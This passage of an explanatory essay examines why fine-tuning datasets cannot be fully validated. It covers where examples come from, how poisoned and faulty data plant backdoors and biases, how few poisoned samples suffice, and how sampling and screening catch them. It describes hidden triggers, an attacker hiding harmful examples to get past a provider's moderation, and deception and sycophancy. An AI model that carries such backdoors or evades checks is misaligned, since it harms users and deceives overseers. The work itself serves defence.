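# Why fine-tuning data cannot be fully validated, and what follows when a compromised model is deployed

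## What fine-tuning data is and how bad examples get into it

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build it in stages. During pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. It can then continue almost any passage but has not been trained for a particular task. In fine-tuning, the developers, or another organisation that has adopted their model, train it further on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, such as a skill or a house style. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST of attacks on AI systems, similarly defines fine-tuning as adapting a pre-trained model to a task or domain with data for that task.

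Fine-tuning datasets vary widely in size. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50. The dataset behind Tülu 3, an open model from the American institute Allen AI, holds 939,344 examples, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025). Nvidia has published a mixture of more than 40 million, which *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) ranks as the largest open collection of its type. An organisation about to train on such a set would want to confirm that the training will have no unwanted effects. But people cannot read that much text, and even reading all of it would not establish what the training will do.

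### One example, and what training does with it

A fine-tuning example usually consists of a prompt and the response the model should learn to give. OpenAI's guide contains ten examples about the weather. In one of them, the prompt is "What is the weather in San Francisco?" and the response is a request to run the software function get_current_weather with the location "San Francisco, USA" and the format "celsius". The example also describes the function the model can call, giving its name, its purpose and the two inputs it needs, a place and a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The only other content is one technical setting. The other nine examples differ only in the city.

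Training compares the response in the example with what the model would have written. More exactly, it computes how probable the model currently makes the desired response, and then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise that probability. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

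Here N is the number of examples, x is a prompt, y is its response, and p is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to the response given the prompt. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes the effect as making the expert's solution "a likely completion to the prompt, token by token". Training usually runs through the set several times.

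Every example contributes a term of the same form to that sum. The formula doesn't include who wrote the response, whether it is true, or what it was for, so training adjusts the weights to fit a bad example in the same way as a good one.

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down. Organisations can still fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that newer methods have made fine-tuning cheap enough for individual developers.

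### Where the examples come from

Some fine-tuning examples come from the organisation's own staff, who write them or take them from records. Anyone with permission to edit the data file can corrupt it deliberately, and an honest employee can do so by accident, for instance by copying answers from an outdated manual.

Much of the handwritten material comes from contractors. Mercor, an American company that sells training data, has about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". It follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project with several hundred workers. They made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then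 reviewed the result. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. A civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Any of these writers, or a reviewer, could slip in an example of their own design. Ordinary error is probably more common. Katya began her next project, grading chatbot conversations, on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. The supplier can also be attacked. A supply-chain attack, which reaches a company through something it gets from others, hit Mercor in March 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese business report. The report does not mention tampering with training data.

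Organisations also download datasets that others have published. The Tülu 3 team started from more than 23 million candidate prompts in over 20 sources, including conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant and older research collections. Anyone who trains on the finished mixture depends on the people who wrote for those sources, the people who have repackaged them since, and anyone who can log in to the account that hosts the file. This dependence is why there is interest in records of where data came from.

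Language models also write much of the data used for fine-tuning. In the usual procedure, which OpenAI's guide describes, a large model answers a batch of prompts, the developer keeps the answers that meet some standard, and a smaller, cheaper model trains on them. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, gathered responses from more than 50 open models, and a mixture they built from these outperformed the Tülu 3 mixture with 40% as many examples. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that removing the synthetic exercises for mathematics, coding and instruction-following lowered scores in those skills. But any habit or error of the model that writes the responses will pass into them, and anyone who can change that model or its instructions can alter the examples it produces.

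Logs of real use are the source most open to strangers. WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, supplied part of the Tülu 3 mixture. If a service trains on its logs, what a user types can end up in the training set, and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) showed that outsiders who contribute in such ways can influence the resulting model. Agents are models that work through a task by running software and reading the results, so their logs may also contain the web pages and files they opened. Text from those pages could then enter the training data even if its author had never used the service.

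### Poisoned examples, faulty examples and backdoors

A poisoned example is one that somebody added or altered on purpose so that training on it produces behaviour the organisation does not want. A faulty example, such as a wrong answer or a slanted article, does harm that nobody intended.

Bad examples can enter fine-tuning data without an attack, as happened at OpenAI. After the launch of its model GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in the model's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose reward signal was meant to mark good answers but happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the habit spread because the model produced more of the rewarded answers,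 and some of those went into the fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data of the later GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspicious numbers that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI dropped the personality and the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the data. A reviewer who saw one of these answers alone would have had little reason to object to it.

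The goblins turned up in all sorts of conversations. Other bad examples install a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present in its input. For example, a customer-service model might answer in English until a certain surname appears in a message, and from then on answer in French. Vassilev and colleagues add that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise people would notice the behaviour. A trigger need not be a word. Li and colleagues list long templates, themes and choice of language among the triggers in recent research, and prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions.

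In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor of almost exactly this sort into a family of English-French models. They scattered through the training data 25,600 texts in which an English passage contains three particular Latin words and then continues in French, and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different Latin sequence. Each poisoned text appeared only once among trillions of tokens. The team then tried the triggers on 1,000 fresh documents. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6% of the time. The largest, with 24 billion, did so 99.3% and 99.0% of the time. Researchers call the share of test prompts on which a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour the attack success rate.

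Godey and colleagues planted their triggers during pre-training, so their numbers do not apply directly to fine-tuning. They also announced what they had done so that others could practise detection on the models. Someone who tested the models without the Latin words would have had no reason to suspect anything. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) used a similar switch from English to German while measuring how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs.

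Conditional behaviour can be normal. Nvidia's mixture, for example, deliberately trains a model to reason at length in one mode and to skip the reasoning in another. A backdoor is conditional behaviour that the organisation does not want. A compromised model is any model that has learned unwanted behaviour from poisoned or faulty data, whether or not anyone knows it. The term does not imply that anyone is to blame.

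### Malice, carelessness and outside interference

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways that bad examples get into fine-tuning data, which differ in who, if anyone, intends harm. In malicious fine-tuning, the person training the model wants it to misbehave and hides harmful examples among innocent ones to get past the model provider's checks. In imperfect curation, there is no attacker. For example, a company that wants a politically balanced model to edit news articles might ask for training articles with diverse perspectives on every issue. If the articles it collects lean to one side on some issues, the model learns that lean. In data contamination, an outsider puts harmful material where developers are likely to collect it.

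Validation is a problem when bad examples come from contamination or imperfect curation, because the organisation means well and would act on a warning. A malicious fine-tuner already knows what is wrong with the data and does not need validation to find it.

Bowen and colleagues tested whether larger models pick up bad examples more readily. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Bad examples made up 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of each set, so at most 100. To imitate the newspaper case, they had Anthropic's Claude 3 write questions about Joe Biden and answer them in the style of a Fox News personality, then mixed these questions and answers with passages from books. They held back 50 of the questions to measure how far each model's answers shifted after fine-tuning. The contamination set contained code that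 was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but had a security hole when it gave 2025.

Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the relationship with size was statistically significant for political slant and for compliance with harmful requests, but not for the code that depended on the year. Google's Gemma 2 series was the exception, with the larger versions learning less. Its smallest version was unusually susceptible for its size, which may explain the reversal better than any robustness in the larger ones. The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial models through OpenAI's own service. The service's moderation system blocked GPT-4o mini after training on the slanted set, but it did not block GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which reached nearly the maximum score for bias.

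By the time Bowen and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference in 2025, newer models had begun to replace the ones they tested, and the trend with model size now looks less general. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size. Their attacks were different, and they tested some of them only on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so their finding qualifies the trend but hardly refutes it. The newspaper simulation is also cruder than the scenario it represents. Imitation television commentary among passages from novels is a much stronger slant than an archive that leans a little on a few subjects, and even the lowest rate, 0.5%, may be far above what an outsider could achieve in data from the open web. Still, a hundred examples or fewer out of 5,000,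 with no trigger and no disguise, were enough to bias how several models treated a subject.

### Reading an example and validating it

The newspaper company's editors could have read and approved every article in their collection. Newspapers print articles that argue one side of a question daily, and such an article is not a mistake. The problem is the proportion of articles on each side, which an editor can't see by reading any single article.

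OpenAI's weather examples show the same thing on a small scale. All ten cities are American, and all ten responses ask for the temperature in Celsius, although the function also offers Fahrenheit. Each response is a good answer to its prompt, but together they push a model towards Celsius for people who mostly think in Fahrenheit. Whoever wrote the examples may not have intended this.

Someone reading an example can judge whether the response suits the prompt. Validating the example also requires establishing that training on it, along with the rest of the set, will not produce unwanted behaviour. This means predicting how the fine-tuned model, which does not exist yet, will respond to prompts that nobody has written. The example's text is not enough for that prediction, because the outcome also depends on the other examples and on the model being trained.

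## Reading every example, or only a sample

A careful reader can catch wrong answers, clumsy tampering and text that pushes an agenda in a dataset, but cannot tell from reading it what training on it will do. People can do much of this checking by hand when the dataset is small. PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, has a fine-tuning set of 77,574 examples, and its developers have described in unusual detail how they checked it.

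*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that hired more than 50 university graduates as annotators, on employment contracts. New annotators trained for four weeks, and the team met every week. A senior annotator with a doctorate reviewed every example (the project calls them "instructions") and sent back comments on anything doubtful.

Even here, that review probably covered only about half of the set. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that people wrote or adapted 38,106 of the training examples. Another 33,789 came from templates that turned existing language resources into prompts and responses, and language models generated the other 5,679. Annotators did the review as part of their own workflow, and the project describes supervision of the machine-written examples as limited.

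Some of the faults were subtle enough that only a practised reader would catch them. Pęzik and colleagues show a Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4, requesting an appointment with a professor. It follows the prompt but opens with a word-for-word translation of the English formula about hoping the message finds you well, which sounds wrong in Polish. They also found that fewer than 100 well-written e-mails, little more than 0.1% of the set, were enough to teach the model Polish conventions, such as starting the line after the greeting with a lower-case letter. Presumably, a similar number of badly written e-mails could have taught it the wrong conventions.

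### How long one reading takes

The first fine-tuning stage of OLMo 2, another open model from Allen AI, used 939,000 examples, as Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, report. This is about the size of the Tülu 3 set. Suppose that the examples average 1,400 tokens, which gives about 1.3 billion tokens in all. A token of English is roughly three-quarters of a word, and 238 words a minute is a typical speed for an adult reading silently. One person who read everything once would need

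$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^9 \times 0.75}{238 \times 60} \approx 68{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

With 1,800 working hours in a year, this comes to 38 person-years.

Nvidia's open mixture has about 40 million examples. If their average length is the same, reading them all would take about 2.9 million hours, or more than 1,600 person-years.

Nvidia has not exceeded that count with its newer models. It trained one on more than 18 million samples, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and a larger model on more than 7 million, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The first figure may include repeats, since Nvidia repeated its smaller datasets many times.

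But the number of examples is a poor guide to the amount of text. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* describes a collection that one could count as 230,935 session logs or as 26 million user prompts, because a session averages about 113 prompts. Individual examples can also be long. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for its latest models, Nvidia dropped every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens, so each remaining one takes at least 16 minutes to read. Some of the company's examples run to 512,000 tokens, which would take about 27 hours to read.

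The total therefore depends on the number of tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a first fine-tuning stage of 204,800 sequences, each holding up to 294,912 tokens and usually packed with several examples. That makes up to about 60 billion tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Hours for one reading | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM, 77,574 examples | 109 million* | 5,700 | 3 |
| OLMo 2, 939,000 examples | 1.3 billion* | 68,000 | 38 |
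| Nvidia's open mixture, 40 million examples | 56 billion* | 2.9 million | 1,600 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, first stage | up to 60 billion | 3.2 million | 1,800 |

*Assuming 1,400 tokens per example.

Developers also train models far more often than they release them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* mentions a run on about 33 billion tokens that was done only to compare two versions of a model before the real fine-tuning. Reading that text would take about 960 person-years.

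Some companies could afford to have every example read. The 30,000 people who work for Mercor each week could together read the OLMo 2 set in an afternoon, for about $2 million at $30 an hour. Reading Nvidia's mixture would cost nearly $90 million, which few organisations would spend on a single check. Even with the OLMo 2 set, each reader would see only about 31 examples, too few to notice a slant like the one in the newspaper's articles.

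### Checking takes longer than reading

These figures cover only the time needed to read the words. Checking an answer can take much longer, particularly in specialist fields. *Finch* (2025) describes how five experts built and checked a set of finance and accounting tasks based on spreadsheets. Two other people usually reviewed each task, about 40% of the tasks needed at least one round of revision, and more than 20 tasks went through three rounds or more. The work took over 700 hours, including the time spent writing the tasks. *Finch* is a test for AI systems rather than training data, but an organisation that fine-tunes a model on financial work would face the same kind of checking.

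For *A corpus of preposition supersenses in English web reviews* (2016), trained students took about an hour per 100 sentences to mark the meaning of each preposition, for instance whether "at" refers to a place or a time. If a sentence averages 15 words, they worked at 25 words a minute, roughly a tenth of reading speed. At that pace, the OLMo 2 set would take more than 350 person-years.

Two students marked every sentence independently, and in most batches they agreed on 60% to 78% of cases. If each was right with probability *a*, and they never made the same mistake, they would agree with probability *a*², which implies that each was right roughly 77% to 88% of the time. The students had experience of similar work and followed written definitions, though the distinctions were unusually fine. A third, more expert annotator settled the disagreements, which added to the work.

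Most fine-tuning examples don't have even an agreement score. Pęzik and colleagues decided against using such scores because writing an e-mail or holding a conversation has no single correct result. Publishers of fine-tuning sets also rarely state what share of their examples are wrong. The PLLuM project offers some indirect evidence. Its annotators adapted several thousand examples from open English datasets and found many of them simplistic or erroneous. The team also machine-translated English data for a separate set of preference judgments, which show which of several answers people prefer. Kocoń and colleagues report that only about 5% of the translations passed human checks, though this figure reflects the quality of the translation as well as that of the original data.

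People also tire, and they avoid the hardest items. On the preference set, senior reviewers spot-checked each batch and looked for signs of fatigue. Annotators could discard an item if it needed specialist knowledge they lacked or if a reasonable internet search could not verify it. The project capped discards at 5% for one type of task and 40% for another. Allowing discards is sensible, since a guess would be worse than no judgment. But if an organisation trains on the items its reviewers skipped, its most difficult examples will have been checked the least.

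Code is also hard to check by reading, because a program can look correct and fail when it runs. Nvidia compiled every candidate in one set of programs written for its graphics chips and compared the numerical output with the right answer, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Passing such a test shows that a program works on the inputs tried, but does not rule out a security hole.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

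Reading only a sample would matter little if harmful behaviour needed a large share of bad examples, since any reader would soon come across some. The most extensive evidence on how many are needed is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger datasets are harder to poison, because the same percentage means more documents. The researchers tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, regardless of the dataset's size.

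The team pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each dataset and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total. The backdoor was crude, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test it, the team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish.

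The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to indicate noticeably damaged text. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

A second set of experiments used a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The team took an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters halfway through its pre-training and continued training it with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The backdoor required more of them when they were concentrated in the same training steps. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how slowly depended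 on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples.

In the fine-tuning experiments, which are the most relevant here, the team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and ran each setting five times. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. They got the same result for this backdoor and for the language switch when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. Without the trigger, Llama still refused harmful requests, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

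The number 250 should not be treated as a threshold for fine-tuning, because it comes from pre-training and from one simple behaviour. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, and they did not test whether the backdoors from pre-training would survive the safety training that normally follows. Their largest fine-tuning set had about 100,000 clean examples, so a claim about sets of a million or more is an extrapolation.

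Still, other studies found similar numbers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Bowen and colleagues shifted their models' political slant with datasets that contained between 25 and 100 bad examples. Both studies used older models, but a reviewer can reasonably worry about bad examples on the order of a few hundred.

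### What a random sample can find

An organisation that cannot read the whole set can read a random part of it. Suppose the set has *N* examples, of which *k* are bad, and reviewers read *n* of them. Any particular bad example has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out. The chance that all *k* of them stay out is approximately

$$P(\text{no bad example in the sample}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}$$

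This is an approximation because the draws are not quite independent, but for large sets the difference is negligible.

Reading 1,000 examples from a set of 1,000,000 would take about 74 hours at the lengths assumed above. If 250 examples in the full set are poisoned, the chance that reviewers see none of them is 0.999 to the power of 250, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of seeing at least one. The figure of 250 is only an illustration, borrowed from the pre-training experiments.

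To find out how much they must read for a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/k}\right)$$

With these numbers, *n* is about 11,900, which takes one person nearly 880 hours, or half a working year.

This is expensive but feasible, and an organisation with a lot at stake might well do it. But the number of examples to read, *n*, grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, *N*. If the attacker still needs only 250 poisoned examples in a set of 40 million, reviewers have to read about 476,000 examples, which takes 19 person-years. Adding clean examples makes the poisoned ones harder to find and, if the fine-tuning results hold at this scale, does little to weaken their effect.

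Sampling works far better on common faults. If 1% of the examples are bad, reading about 300 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That chance depends on the share of bad examples and hardly at all on the size of the set. A few days of reading can reveal that a supplier's answers are often wrong, or that a conversion script has cut off the ends of responses. Every set is therefore worth sampling, whatever the risk of poisoning.

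It is easy to read too much into a clean sample. If reviewers read 1,000 random examples and find nothing bad, they can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the set is bad, provided they would have recognised a bad example. A set of a million could still contain about 3,000 bad examples.

The rule for acting on a sample matters as much as its size. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a project in which people judged videos, inspectors checked a random 20% of every batch of annotations, and a different annotator redid the whole batch if more than 10% of those checked had errors. This rule is good for catching an annotator who has misunderstood the task. The same inspection of the set of a million would cover 200,000 examples and almost certainly include some of the poisoned ones, about 50 on average. But 50 in 200,000 is 0.025%, one four-hundredth of the limit, so the set would pass. When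 the poisoning is deliberate, the process has to stop after a single confirmed case.

### When reviewers miss what they see

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every bad example they read. If they recognise only a share *r*, called their recall, each bad example has a chance of *rn*/*N* of being both drawn and recognised, so the sample must be 1/*r* times as large. At a recall of one half, reviewers would have to read 23,800 examples instead of 11,900.

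| Bad examples in 1,000,000 | Share that reviewers recognise | Examples to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | all | 300 | 22 |
| 250 | all | 11,900 | 880 |
| 250 | half | 23,800 | 1,750 |
| 250 | one in ten | 119,000 | 8,760 |
| 100 | all | 29,500 | 2,170 |

Reviewers may miss nearly all examples of some kinds of bad data. In the newspaper case of Bowen and colleagues, slanted texts made up at least 0.5% of the poisoned sets, so a sample of 600 would very probably contain at least one. But a reviewer who judged that text by itself would approve it. A larger sample helps only if somebody compares the texts with one another. Even experts who have read a set may misjudge what it will do to a model.

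An organisation can measure its reviewers' recall by giving them examples it already knows to be good or bad. *MultiProSE* (2025), which describes a collection of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, used a version of this method. In each round the team mixed in 100 texts with known answers, and it discarded annotation that scored below 70% on them. A fine-tuning team could similarly plant 100 bad examples in the reviewers' sample and count how many they flag. It would have to remove the planted examples before training.

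If the reviewers flag 50 of the 100, the best estimate of recall is 50%, plus or minus about ten percentage points. To be safe, the team would plan for 40% and read about 29,800 examples instead of 23,800. But the estimate holds only for bad examples that resemble the planted ones. Reviewers who spot planted wrong answers may still miss a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary phrase, so a high score doesn't establish that they would catch other kinds of attack, although a low score is evidence of poor reviewing.

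### From one bad example to the rest

A sample of 11,900 examples contains, on average, three of the 250 poisoned ones. Finding those three would reveal the poisoning, but deleting them would leave 247, and the backdoor would probably work about as well as before. Reviewers who read the whole set but recognised only half of the poisoned examples would still leave about 125. A second group that also recognised half would reduce this to about 62, but only if its misses were independent of the first group's, which is unlikely when some examples are harder to recognise than others.

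Finding a bad example is valuable because it tells people what to look for. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that Nvidia's staff audited some of their machine-written data and noticed that certain models had produced reasoning and answers that aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. The company then searched its data for wording such as "our values" or phrases about "our nation" or "our party", and removed every example that matched. OpenAI did much the same with its goblins. The method is sound, but it depends on the remaining bad examples sharing the wording of those already found, so a text that promotes the same narrative without any of the phrases stays in the set.

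Which examples people read also affects what they can conclude. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia translated safety examples into six languages, translated them back into English, and dropped those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10 to 15% per language. Staff then spot-checked the translations with the highest and lowest scores. This could confirm that the filter was removing obvious failures, but estimating the error rate for the translations in between would have required a random sample.

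Reviewers can make random sampling more useful by drawing a separate sample from each source. Suppose that all 250 poisoned examples are in a batch of 5,000 from a single contributor. One in 20 examples in that batch is poisoned, so reading 60 of its examples at random gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. A random sample of 1,000 from the whole set would include only about five examples from that contributor. Finding a poisoned example would also point to the person responsible, or at least to the file, and the organisation could set aside all 5,000 examples without recognising the other poisoned ones.

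Splitting the set by source helps only if the organisation reads small or doubtful sources more heavily than their size would suggest. If the million examples come from 50 equal sources and the organisation has no reason to suspect any of them more than the others, a 95% chance of catching a batch of 250 bad examples, whichever source it is in, takes about 238 examples from each. That is 11,900 in total, the same as when sampling the whole set. The organisation should therefore read more from sources where strangers can contribute, such as logs of real use, from new suppliers, and from small datasets that training will repeat. Nvidia runs through such datasets many times, so a single bad example in one of them can count for several.

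Sampling source by source requires a reliable record of where each example came from, and it assumes that the attacker used one source. If the attacker's 250 examples are spread evenly over all 50 sources, each source contains five, and sampling this way does no better than drawing from the whole set at random.

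## Screening the whole set with software

Screening means running every example through software that keeps it, removes it or flags it for a person to check. Language models can now do this at a price a small company can afford. Google Cloud charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models, so reading the 1.3 billion tokens of the OLMo 2 set once costs $390, or half that if the customer can wait for batch processing. DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens for V4.1 Flash outside peak hours, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), which brings the cost to 1,300 yuan, or less than $200.

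The cost of screening grows with the amount of text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun on its model of that name, describes a set of 871,000 examples, slightly fewer than OLMo 2's, that contains 7.23 billion tokens. The table compares the cheap Google model with Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models, which costs $4 per million input tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 Argon | People at $30 an hour |
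|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.3 billion* | $390 | $5,200 | $2 million |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 7.23 billion | $2,170 | $28,900 | $11 million |
| Nvidia's open mixture | 56 billion* | $16,800 | $224,000 | $88 million |

*Assuming 1,400 tokens per example.

These prices cover only input. The model must also reread its instructions with each example and write a verdict. With 500 tokens of instructions and a 50-token verdict, the cost of screening the OLMo 2 set with the cheap model rises from $390 to about $650. Reasoning is billed as output, which costs more than input. If Gemini 4 Argon wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each example, at $20 per million, the total would be about $26,000, still little more than 1% of what human readers would cost.

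An organisation can therefore now afford to run software over every example. The hard part is telling which examples are bad, and the available methods differ mainly in the assumptions behind them about what a bad example looks like.

### Known wording and repeated text

The simplest filters apply fixed rules. The Tülu 3 team deleted empty messages and examples that contained certain words, such as "OpenAI". StepFun's rules removed endless repetition, harmful content and personal information. The company then used specialised models to find text that mixes languages unnaturally, and removed examples that overlap with the benchmarks it uses to score its models. The benchmark filter masks digits before comparing texts, so it also catches test questions with changed numbers.

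Liquid AI, the American company behind the LFM2 models, also removes semantic duplicates, which are texts that mean nearly the same thing in different words. This step removed more data than any other part of its filtering, according to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025).

Developers use these filters mainly to improve quality. The filters catch poison only if it repeats or contains something on a list, as crude poison often does. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function*, built two poisoned sets to test detection methods. One had 50,000 examples, mostly harmless language tasks. In 1,000 of them, Li replaced people's names with "James Bond" and changed the label to positive, so that a model would learn to rate any text with that name favourably. The other contained school mathematics problems. In 1% of these, Li replaced the names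 with "James Bond" and the answer with "James Bond always wins."

Counting identical responses would expose the poisoned mathematics problems in seconds. A list of the most frequent names would probably expose the other set. Neither count needs a language model, and both are worth running on any dataset. They would miss poisoned examples that share a theme or style but no wording.

### Examples that look out of place

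An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can treat each list as a point in space and flag the points far from the others, which removes the need for a list of suspicious words. This method relies on bad examples being unusual and good ones being ordinary, and neither is always true. In a mostly English set, it would flag a hundred well-written Polish e-mails but miss a slanted newspaper article, because the article's embedding would be close to those of other newspaper articles.

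*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three outlier detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples.

Training loss is another measure of how unusual an example is. It is high when the model assigns the response a low probability, so a defender might remove the examples with the highest loss. Li tried this on the set of 50,000 and found no poisoned examples among the top 1,000. Since 2% of the set was poisoned, 1,000 examples drawn at random would have contained about 20, so the filter did worse than chance. This is probably because all the poisoned examples followed one simple rule, which the model learned easily.

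### Language models as judges

A language model can also score an example directly against written criteria. Liquid AI has several models score each answer for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and sets a different threshold for each source. Its own curated datasets needed little filtering, while some open ones lost much more. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and web search, whose developers screened a set of 4.9 million examples with rules and model scoring. They sorted the examples into quality tiers instead of using a single pass mark, so they can decide later how strict to be.

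Judges respond to meaning, so they can recognise a wrong answer however it is phrased. They are probably the best tool for finding ordinary faults in a large set. But a judge that sees one example at a time would approve all ten of OpenAI's weather examples, just as a human reader would.

A developer could instead show the judge many examples together and ask what training on them would do. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Forecasters then predicted, for each combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour, whether fine-tuning had made the misbehaviour clearly more common. The team scored each forecaster by the probability that it would rank a case where the misbehaviour had become clearly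 more common above a case where it had not, so guessing would score 0.5.

Leading language models did little better than that. The team gave each one 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the model and a definition of the misbehaviour, and the language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a version of the test where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time.

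Chen and colleagues got a score of 0.80 by dividing up the task. One model searched the dataset and wrote a short report on any harmful patterns. A model then used the report to rate how coherently the data pushed towards each misbehaviour, and the highest rating served as a measure of how broadly harmful the set was. A simple statistical formula combined the ratings with how often fine-tuning had produced that misbehaviour in earlier cases and how often the target model already showed it. Given the same numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were less accurate. Language models seem to be more useful for rating data than for forecasting its effects unaided.

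These results come from datasets of about 1,000 examples. When the team mixed bad examples into real data, at least 10% of the total was bad, whereas 250 in a million is 0.025%. A forecast for the whole set would be unlikely to reflect so few bad examples.

The team also used the forecasts to choose which examples to remove from a set of 1,000. The examples came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and had all passed OpenAI's content filter. Four models gave fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on the remaining examples than after fine-tuning on the full set, but the results were mixed when compared with removing the same number at random. In open-ended conversations, which are closer to real use, the improvement was within the margin of error. The method can find examples that a content filter misses, but the evidence that removing them makes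 a model safer is still weak.

### Estimating how much each example changes the model

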